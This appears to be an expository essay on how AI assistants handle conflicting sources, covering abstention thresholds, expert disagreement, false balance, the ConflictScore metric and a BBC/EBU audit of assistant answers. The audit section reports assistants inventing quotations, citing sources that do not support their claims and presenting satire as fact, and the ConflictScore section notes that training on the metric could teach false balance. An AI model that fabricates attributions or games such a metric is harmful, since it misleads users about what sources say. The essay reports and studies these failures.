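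On ClashEval, abstaining when an answer was rated below 50% helped even though the ratings were far too high. Across all the settings that Pham and Tran tried, it raised the score (correct minus wrong answers, in percentage points) by 1.3 to 34.6 compared with always answering. On GRACE, the gain was 3.0 to 5.9. An answer that gets a low rating even from an overconfident system is very likely to be wrong, so it makes sense that withholding it helps. The wrong answers that still lowered the score were those the selector had rated above 50%.

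The system also attaches a verbal hedge to each of the model's notes about what it knows. Expressing the same confidence in every note lowered the score by 7.1 points with Qwen and 9.3 with Llama. However, the hedge reflects how useful a note is as well as how likely it is to be true. If a note has a 50% chance of being true, the system expresses 67% confidence in it when it bears on the answer and 20% when it is peripheral. These hedges guide the system's next step, and they would mislead a user who read them as the probability that a note is true.

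General-purpose models have done worse. Even the leading models that Igoe and colleagues tested overreacted to new evidence, and most of the models in Schuster and colleagues' study almost never abstained. Xu and colleagues found that misleading context can overturn even a model's most consistent answers, so counting how often a model repeats an answer is a poor substitute for a calibrated probability.

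A developer can correct the ratings by testing the system on questions with known answers. If 80 of 100 answers rated at about 90% are right, the developer can treat that rating as 80%, with a standard error of four percentage points. But ClashEval shows that this correction may fail on a new kind of question or document, so the developer has to repeat the test for each new kind.

### What abstention costs

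*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* shows how many right answers a cautious rule can lose. Its system stores facts for AI agents and doesn't write replies to users, but the choice is similar. The system scores each claim from 0 to 1 by averaging the claim's recency, the strength of its evidence and the record of the agent that made it. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps both claims.

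The researchers compared this rule with simply accepting the latest claim. On their synthetic data, the results imply these average scores, if a right decision earns 1:

| | Latest claim wins | Keep both when scores are close |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, as a share of all cases | 56.8% | 39.9% |
| Wrong decisions, as a share of all cases | 39.8% | 17.8% |
| Average score if an error costs 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
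| Average score if an error costs 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Average score if an error costs 4 | −1.02 | −0.31 |

The cautious rule is better once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.77. At a penalty of 4, both rules do worse than never deciding, because Chow's threshold requires an 80% chance of being right and even the cautious rule is right on only 69% of the cases it decides. A gap of 0.05 between two scores isn't a probability, so it can't be expected to match any particular penalty. EvidentialRAG has the same limitation, since its default cut-offs for answering, reporting and abstaining don't change with the stakes.

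On a set of 495 real questions, the cautious rule replaced a right value with a wrong one only 4 times, compared with 54 for the latest-claim rule, mainly because it left most conflicts undecided. It decided 21% of cases, while the latest-claim rule decided 89%. A version that used only the agents' records, which were identical in this test, still decided 85 cases, so those cases evidently contained no conflict. The full rule therefore settled only about 17 conflicts, and it made all four of its errors on them, a rate of 24%. The latest-claim rule made its 54 errors on about 358 conflicts, a lower rate of 15%, though 17 cases are too few for a firm comparison.

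Keeping both claims also favors the older one in this system. The older claim stays active while the new one waits, so other agents may continue to use the older one. An assistant that abstains can have a similar effect if the user keeps believing what they believed before.

Abstaining also looks more useful on some tests than on others. GenRead answers from the model's memory and often abstains. With Llama, it beat Pham and Tran's system by about 20 points on ClashEval as a whole, but scored 53.9 points lower on the few unaltered documents.

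### Disputes among experts

When websites disagree about a departure time, often one of them is out of date or uses "departure" in a different sense, and tracing the claims to their sources may resolve the disagreement. If experts still disagree after studying the same evidence, that is a sign that the evidence is inconclusive, and an assistant should be less sure of either side.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers how a layperson who cannot judge a subject directly can choose between two experts. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record. He suggests that the past record may be the best guide, because laypeople can later check some predictions, such as the date of an eclipse.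 An expert's past record is similar to source accuracy in truth discovery. An assistant can look for all five kinds of evidence, but language models can be swayed by how a text presents its claims, so they may misjudge an exchange of arguments for some of the same reasons a layperson does.

Goldman argues that the number of people who agree with an expert is weak evidence by itself. A follower's agreement is evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the expert is right than when the expert is wrong. Suppose an expert is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, so the expert's opinion multiplies the odds by four. Ten followers who would repeat anything the expert said leave those odds unchanged. If each follower instead repeats every correct opinion but only 70% of the mistaken ones, each one's agreement multiplies the odds by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and the agreement of three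 who check independently multiplies them by about 2.9. Copy detection discounts copied votes for the same reason.

In *When Experts Disagree*, David Coady (2006) replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. Even uncritical followers can provide some evidence, because they chose whom to follow. If people tend to follow the more reliable experts, a large following is a sign of reliability for someone who knows nothing else about the expert. In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, Jennifer Lackey (2013) argues that people can rely on someone else's opinion while monitoring that person for signs of error, so a dependent opinion can still add evidence.

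These replies apply better to experts than to websites. A scientist who accepts a colleague's result has usually had some chance and some ability to notice a mistake, while a website that republishes a news feed may not have checked anything. Ten specialists who reach the same conclusion therefore deserve more weight than ten pages that repeat it, although experts can also rely on the same misleading evidence.

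An assistant should usually investigate and then answer when websites disagree, but report the disagreement when informed, independent experts are evenly split. It is hard to tell from search results which kind of disagreement the assistant has found, because ten websites may be quoting the two sides of one expert dispute, or five of them may be quoting the same expert.

### Arguments for settling the question

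According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. The update also reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so users may have disliked excessive certainty too. But user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an answer should have mentioned a conflict, because a user who never learns that the sources disagreed has nothing to complain about until the answer turns out to be wrong.

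Needless hedging can also hide what is known. Cattan and colleagues give the example of a search for where peaches come from. Some pages say that peaches originated in China, while another recommends the peaches of a farm in California. These pages don't conflict, so a reply that listed China and California as rival answers would create a disagreement that doesn't exist. Defenders of reporting can reply that such an assistant has misunderstood the question, and that a good report is more informative than a bare answer. For example, a reader who learns that one height for Everest dates from 1955 and another from 2020 knows more than a reader who gets only a number. But the report takes longer to read, and many people who ask for the height need only the number.

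A third argument for answering is that the assistant can often weigh the evidence better than the user. It can compare ten long pages, including their dates and definitions, in seconds. However, a user who can't repeat that comparison can't catch a mistake in it. The assistant can reduce this problem by including the deciding reason in its answer, for example that the other sources are all older.

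### Arguments for reporting

Reporting a disagreement makes it easier to hold someone accountable, because the user can check each answer against its named source and complain to whoever published the error. When an assistant gives one unattributed answer that proves wrong, the user can't tell whether a website was mistaken or the model misread it. But an assistant can name its sources and still reach a conclusion. Reporting can also be a way to avoid responsibility, because the assistant chooses which answers to list and then leaves the user to bear the consequences of picking one.

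Chow's rule can't be applied to contested values if no fact would make one answer right. An assistant that picks a side anyway gives millions of people advice based on its developer's views or the accidents of its training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published instructions for its models, gives a similar reason for neutrality, that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". One reply is that neutrality can also be wrong, and OpenAI makes an exception for questions such as whether slavery should be legal. Another is that most practical questions mix values with facts. Whether unlimited vacation time is good for employees, another of Cattan and colleagues' examples, depends partly on what people want from a job and partly on how many days off they take. An assistant can answer the factual part, if the evidence allows, and leave the rest open.

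The third argument is about scale. Suppose a million people ask the same question. If each consults a different adviser who is independently right 90% of the time, about 100,000 people get a wrong answer. If they all consult one assistant with the same accuracy, there is a 10% chance that all one million get a wrong answer. The expected number of people misled is the same in both cases. But if harm grows with the square of that number, as it might when many people make the same bad investment, the expected harm is ten times as large with the single assistant.

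When everyone consults the same assistant, each person can become more accurate while the group's majority becomes less accurate. By Condorcet's theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. If all 101 adopt the answer of an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 90% of the time. If the assistant reported the evidence instead, their judgments might stay somewhat independent, although people who read the same report would still tend to make the same mistakes.

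The best reply is that scale also magnifies the benefits. The developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, which is impossible with a million separate advisers. Unnecessary reports of disagreement also reach everyone, and if a million people each spend a minute on a settled question, they lose nearly 17,000 hours in total. Scale is therefore a stronger reason to find and correct errors quickly than to report every disagreement. It justifies reporting mainly where errors would be hard to notice or reverse.

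### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives different instructions for facts and for values. On factual questions, models should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, they should generally give relevant context without taking a stance. If several views are significant, they should present the strongest arguments for each and give attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". If there is no valid opposing view, they should answer plainly.

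OpenAI's rule of thumb is that an assistant should mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and be more explicit when an error could cause serious harm. This is close to the reasoning behind Chow's rule. OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Ranking the outcomes doesn't determine how likely an answer must be to be right before an assistant should give it confidently. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Hedging is then never the best choice, because a confident answer does better when the probability of being right is above 50%, and no answer does better when it is below. If a confident wrong answer is instead worth −4, the ranking is unchanged, but hedging is best when that probability is between 50% and 87.5%.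 The ranking also has no obvious place for a report that lists a right answer beside a wrong one.

It also remains open whether an assistant should go by how widely a belief is accepted or by the evidence for it, since a popular belief can have little evidence behind it. By default, OpenAI's models should express doubt in words rather than percentages, so a user may not be able to tell a 60% answer from an 80% one. They should also omit uncertain details that aren't essential, which keeps replies short but can hide a conflict between sources. Developers can override many of these defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction.

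OpenAI's August 18, 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes matter when a question assumes one side of a dispute, such as when a user asks why a disputed treatment works.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. When it announced the current constitution for its AI model, Claude, it said that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test, but that models can apply them badly in unforeseen situations. It therefore reserves fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours and otherwise explains its reasons. A model could follow a rule to report every conflict between sources and still mislead users by presenting the origin of peaches as a controversy.

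Anthropic asks Claude to meet high standards of honesty, to speak frankly, and to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. When sources conflict, frankness is a reason for Claude to say which source it finds more convincing, while respect for users' own decisions is a reason to show them the disagreement. Anthropic may also issue more specific guidelines, which could set a stricter standard for answering on topics such as medical advice than in ordinary conversation.

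## How to present a disagreement

A useful report of a disagreement gives each answer and names the sources that support it. A reader told only that "sources differ" can't know whether an airline disagrees with a travel blog or with an airport. The assistant should also say how independent the sources are, and describe websites that share a data feed as one source. Often it can't tell where a website got its information, and it should then say so, because readers will otherwise treat the number of websites that agree as evidence.

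The reason for the difference is often the most helpful part, because it can resolve the disagreement, as the dates do for Everest's height. If the assistant has a view about which answer is right, it should also say so and say how confident it is. It should give a percentage only if its probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise a short reason, such as "probably 23:10, because that is the operator's own timetable", is safer, and the reader can check it.

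### An outdated fact

One question in Cattan and colleagues' dataset is how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage. The search results give 35, 37 and 38. A poor answer would be:

> Sources disagree about this. Some give 35 countries, while others give 37 or 38.

All three numbers come from the search results, but the answer makes a growing total look like a controversy. A better one would be:

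> The latest count I found is 38 countries, as of early 2025. Pages that give 35 or 37 are older. The one that gives 35 stops at Greece, and more countries have changed their laws since.

An assistant could guess the order in which the three pages were published, even without dates, because the total has been rising. The guess could be wrong, since lists also differ over what they count as a country.

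### A live scientific dispute

Another question is whether fasting helps people with diabetes. One search result describes a few small studies in which intermittent fasting led to weight loss and lower insulin needs. A second calls it an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, and a third advises people with diabetes against it. A poor answer would be:

> Experts are divided. Some recommend fasting for people with diabetes, and others advise against it.

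A better answer explains what each side's view rests on:

> Intermittent fasting may help some people with diabetes, but the evidence is limited. In a few small studies, people with diabetes who fasted intermittently lost weight and needed less insulin. One page calls fasting an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, but it may rely on the same studies. Another advises people with diabetes not to fast. It lists them alongside children, pregnant women and people with eating disorders, so the concern is probably safety. Fasting can cause dangerously low blood sugar in people who take insulin, so they should ask a doctor first.

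Much of the apparent dispute disappears once the answer treats whether fasting works and whether it is safe as separate questions. The answer leaves open how well fasting works, since that is still unresolved. The answer's extra length is worthwhile because a mistake could injure someone.

### False balance

Giving two answers equal space makes them look equally well supported. If the evidence strongly favours one of them, this false balance misleads readers even when every line of the report is accurate. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) describes the problem in climate reporting and gives COVID-19 coverage as another example. An obvious remedy is to state how many experts are on each side.

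Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough. He showed 393 people the results of a poll of leading economists on one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements, including that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars (93% agreed and 2% disagreed). They were split on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

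All participants saw the percentages, and some also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On statements with broad agreement, those who read the comments thought there was less agreement among the economists and were less likely to think it was enough to guide government policy. On statements that divided the economists, the comments made little difference. Showing the percentages before or after the comments did not change how much agreement people perceived.

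The effect was modest, and it was not statistically significant when Koehler asked how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement. In three similar experiments, people estimated a film's overall score from a count of its good, mixed and bad reviews. Adding excerpts from the best and worst reviews narrowed the gap between their scores for good and mediocre films by at most about one point out of 100 in two experiments, and by almost five points in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it.

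Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested the same remedy on climate change with 714 Americans. Four of the five groups read a mock news article in which climate scientists presented their findings and contrarian scientists then rejected them. Three of those groups first read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, an explanation of how false balance misleads people, or both. Participants then estimated the level of agreement among scientists:

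| What the group read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| Article only | 63.5% |
| Explanation of false balance, then article | 70.0% |
| 97% figure, then article | 86.1% |
| Both, then article | 83.9% |

Stating the figure more than made up for the five-point drop that the article caused. The experiment had no group that read the figure without the article, so it can't show whether the article weakened the figure's effect. Koehler made that comparison and found that paired comments weakened the effect. Giving the share of experts is therefore much better than leaving it out, but it works best without paired quotations.

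A statement about the weight of evidence can also help when people read it after seeing the conflicting views. In three experiments on climate change by Imundo (2021), contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when presented with the consensus view and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. The estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement about the weight of evidence.

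Simply putting more people on the better-supported side seems to be less effective. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 participants, mostly German university students, a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. The debate reduced participants' willingness to get vaccinated about as much when five advocates of vaccination faced one opponent as when there were three people on each side.

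In both experiments that tested it, warning people about false balance before the debate reduced the damage to their confidence in the vaccine and their willingness to get vaccinated. Directly rebutting the opponent's arguments helped more on every measure. Outnumbering the opponent probably failed because a producer chooses the guests, so a five-to-one panel is weak evidence of what experts think. The same problem arises when an assistant cites five pages for one answer and one for the other. The assistant would do better to explain why the weaker answer is wrong.

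### Due weight

Under the due weight rule in Wikipedia's neutrality policy, an article should cover every significant view found in reliable sources, in proportion to its prominence in those sources, not its popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors. An editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view that only a tiny minority holds usually gets no space in a general article, so the article on the Earth doesn't treat a flat Earth as a rival theory.

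Some broadcasters have similar rules. According to Koehler, NPR, the American public radio network, tells reporters in its ethics handbook to acknowledge when the evidence weighs heavily on one side. The BBC's governing body told its journalists in 2014 to find out where scientists agree and make that clear to audiences.

These rules are easiest to follow when somebody has counted how many experts hold each view. Researchers have done this for human-caused climate change, and the University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of economists, but most questions have no such count. An assistant could try to estimate the share of experts who agree from its search results. If it found ten experts and nine agreed, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 60% to 98%, which covers both a serious dispute and near-unanimity. Even that range assumes the ten are a random sample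 of independent experts, which search results are not.

The result also depends on who counts as an expert. Cook and colleagues describe the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which disputed the scientific consensus on climate change and had 105 signatories. A program that counted names would have treated all 105 as dissenting experts, even though many worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied having signed it.

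Without a proper count, an assistant can describe the evidence instead. It might report that a review of all the published trials found no benefit, that the main professional bodies accept that finding, and that one later trial found a benefit. This is less precise than a percentage, but the reader can check it. It may also be less effective, because Koehler cites earlier research in which describing an expert as one of the few who disagreed did not fully undo the effect of false balance.

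### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to measure whether an answer acknowledges contrary evidence. Older measures of factual accuracy treat all the retrieved documents as one body of evidence, so they may count a statement as supported if any document supports it, even if others contradict it. ConflictScore works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short factual statements.
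2. It compares each statement with each document separately, and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Partial support counts as support.
3. A program combines the labels into two scores.

The first score is the share of statements that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second is the average, over all statements, of

(contradicting documents)/(supporting documents + contradicting documents).

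A lower score is better on both measures. If four of an answer's six statements have documents both for and against them, the first score is 4/6, or 0.67. A statement with nine documents for it and one against adds 0.1 to the sum used to calculate the second score, while an even split adds 0.5.

The researchers tested the labelling on 2,293 examples from existing datasets, 1,280 of them with a conflict. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method correctly judged whether there was a conflict 93.5% of the time. It missed about 10% of the conflicts and rarely reported one that wasn't there. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the datasets' own labels.

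They then gave three models conflicting web pages about 100 controversial questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each topic. These are the shares of statements with documents on both sides:

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to hedge | Detailed rules on hedging and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

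About half of the models' statements left out contrary evidence from at least one document, and instructions hardly changed this. But the statements didn't usually reflect the minority view. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's second score was 0.146, which implies that when some documents supported a statement and others contradicted it, fewer than a third of those documents contradicted it on average.

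ConflictScore may also underrate good reports. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions lead a model to write separate statements such as "A reports X" and "B reports Y". ConflictScore can count each statement as one-sided, even though together they give both views and name who holds them. A single vague sentence that mentions both views would score better.

### Rewriting with feedback

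Liu and colleagues also used the method to improve answers to a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model answered from ten Google results, received a list of the conflicts ConflictScore had found, and answered again. For comparison, the researchers tried a prompt that only asked the model to consider the evidence carefully.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Careful prompt | Rewritten with feedback |
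|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

With feedback, all four models scored slightly higher than they did with the careful prompt. The scores imply a test of about 780 questions, so Gemini answered about 17 more questions correctly and the other models between six and nine more each. Among the questions with detected conflicts, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

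One of the paper's examples of a spoiled answer concerned chewing gum in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but after the feedback it wrongly answered that chewing it is also illegal, because several official-looking documents said so.

ConflictScore can't prevent this kind of mistake because it treats all documents as equally trustworthy. Suppose nine pages from health agencies say that vaccines don't cause autism and one campaigner's page says they do. The statement "Vaccines don't cause autism" counts as conflicted. "Some sources link vaccines to autism and others don't" has at least partial support from all ten pages, so it gets a perfect score. A developer who trained a model to minimise ConflictScore could therefore teach it false balance.

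Liu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest weighting documents by reliability. In a first attempt, they had gpt-oss-20b rate the documents before rewriting its answers. This raised its accuracy from 85.03% to 85.19%, a gain of about one question. The method also needs many comparisons for long answers. An answer with 20 statements and ten documents needs 200.

### Whether assistants name their sources correctly

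Attributing each view to a source helps only if the attribution is right. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, examined this in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 news questions in May and June 2025.

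The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as missing sources or statements that the cited page didn't support, were the most common at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so Gemini accounted for more than half of all sourcing problems.

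Some of the errors would defeat the purpose of reporting a disagreement. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented quotations from both sides of the dispute, the union and the city council. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as a factual source. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists misattributed syndicated content as a separate type of error. This error can make copies of one agency report look like independent sources.

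The assistants also rarely admitted they didn't know, declining to answer only 0.5% of questions. When asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

The audit is an imperfect measure of everyday use. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged false attributions to that broadcaster. The journalists also judged products that compete with their employers for readers, although they were well placed to notice when an answer misrepresented their work. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The models behind the 2025 answers, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the assistants of late 2026.

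The EBU (2025) called for continued independent monitoring, but it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Reports from 2026 suggest that the problems remain. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes chatbots failing to screen out an unreliable source. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, audited five leading models for ten weeks and found persistent errors on civic facts that change over time, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

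### What readers trust and what they check

The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that links trust in an AI answer to trust in the news organisations it cites. If that link holds, a false attribution to a respected broadcaster could make a wrong answer more convincing. It could also hurt the broadcaster, since 42% of British adults said that errors in an AI summary would make them trust the original source less.

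Readers who are sceptical of an answer may still rely on it because they don't take the time to check it. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). People may overstate how often they do this, and those who do click may not click every time.

Trust and clicking don't measure whether readers end up with accurate beliefs. In an American survey that the EBU and BBC cite, only 24% of people who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true. The experiments on false balance measured accuracy more directly by comparing people's estimates with the real distribution of opinion. However, their participants read reviews, comments and articles, not answers from an assistant.

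Most readers won't open the links, so the answer itself has to contain whatever they need to judge the disagreement. For example, it should state that one figure is from 2019 and the other from 2026, rather than just "experts disagree" followed by links.
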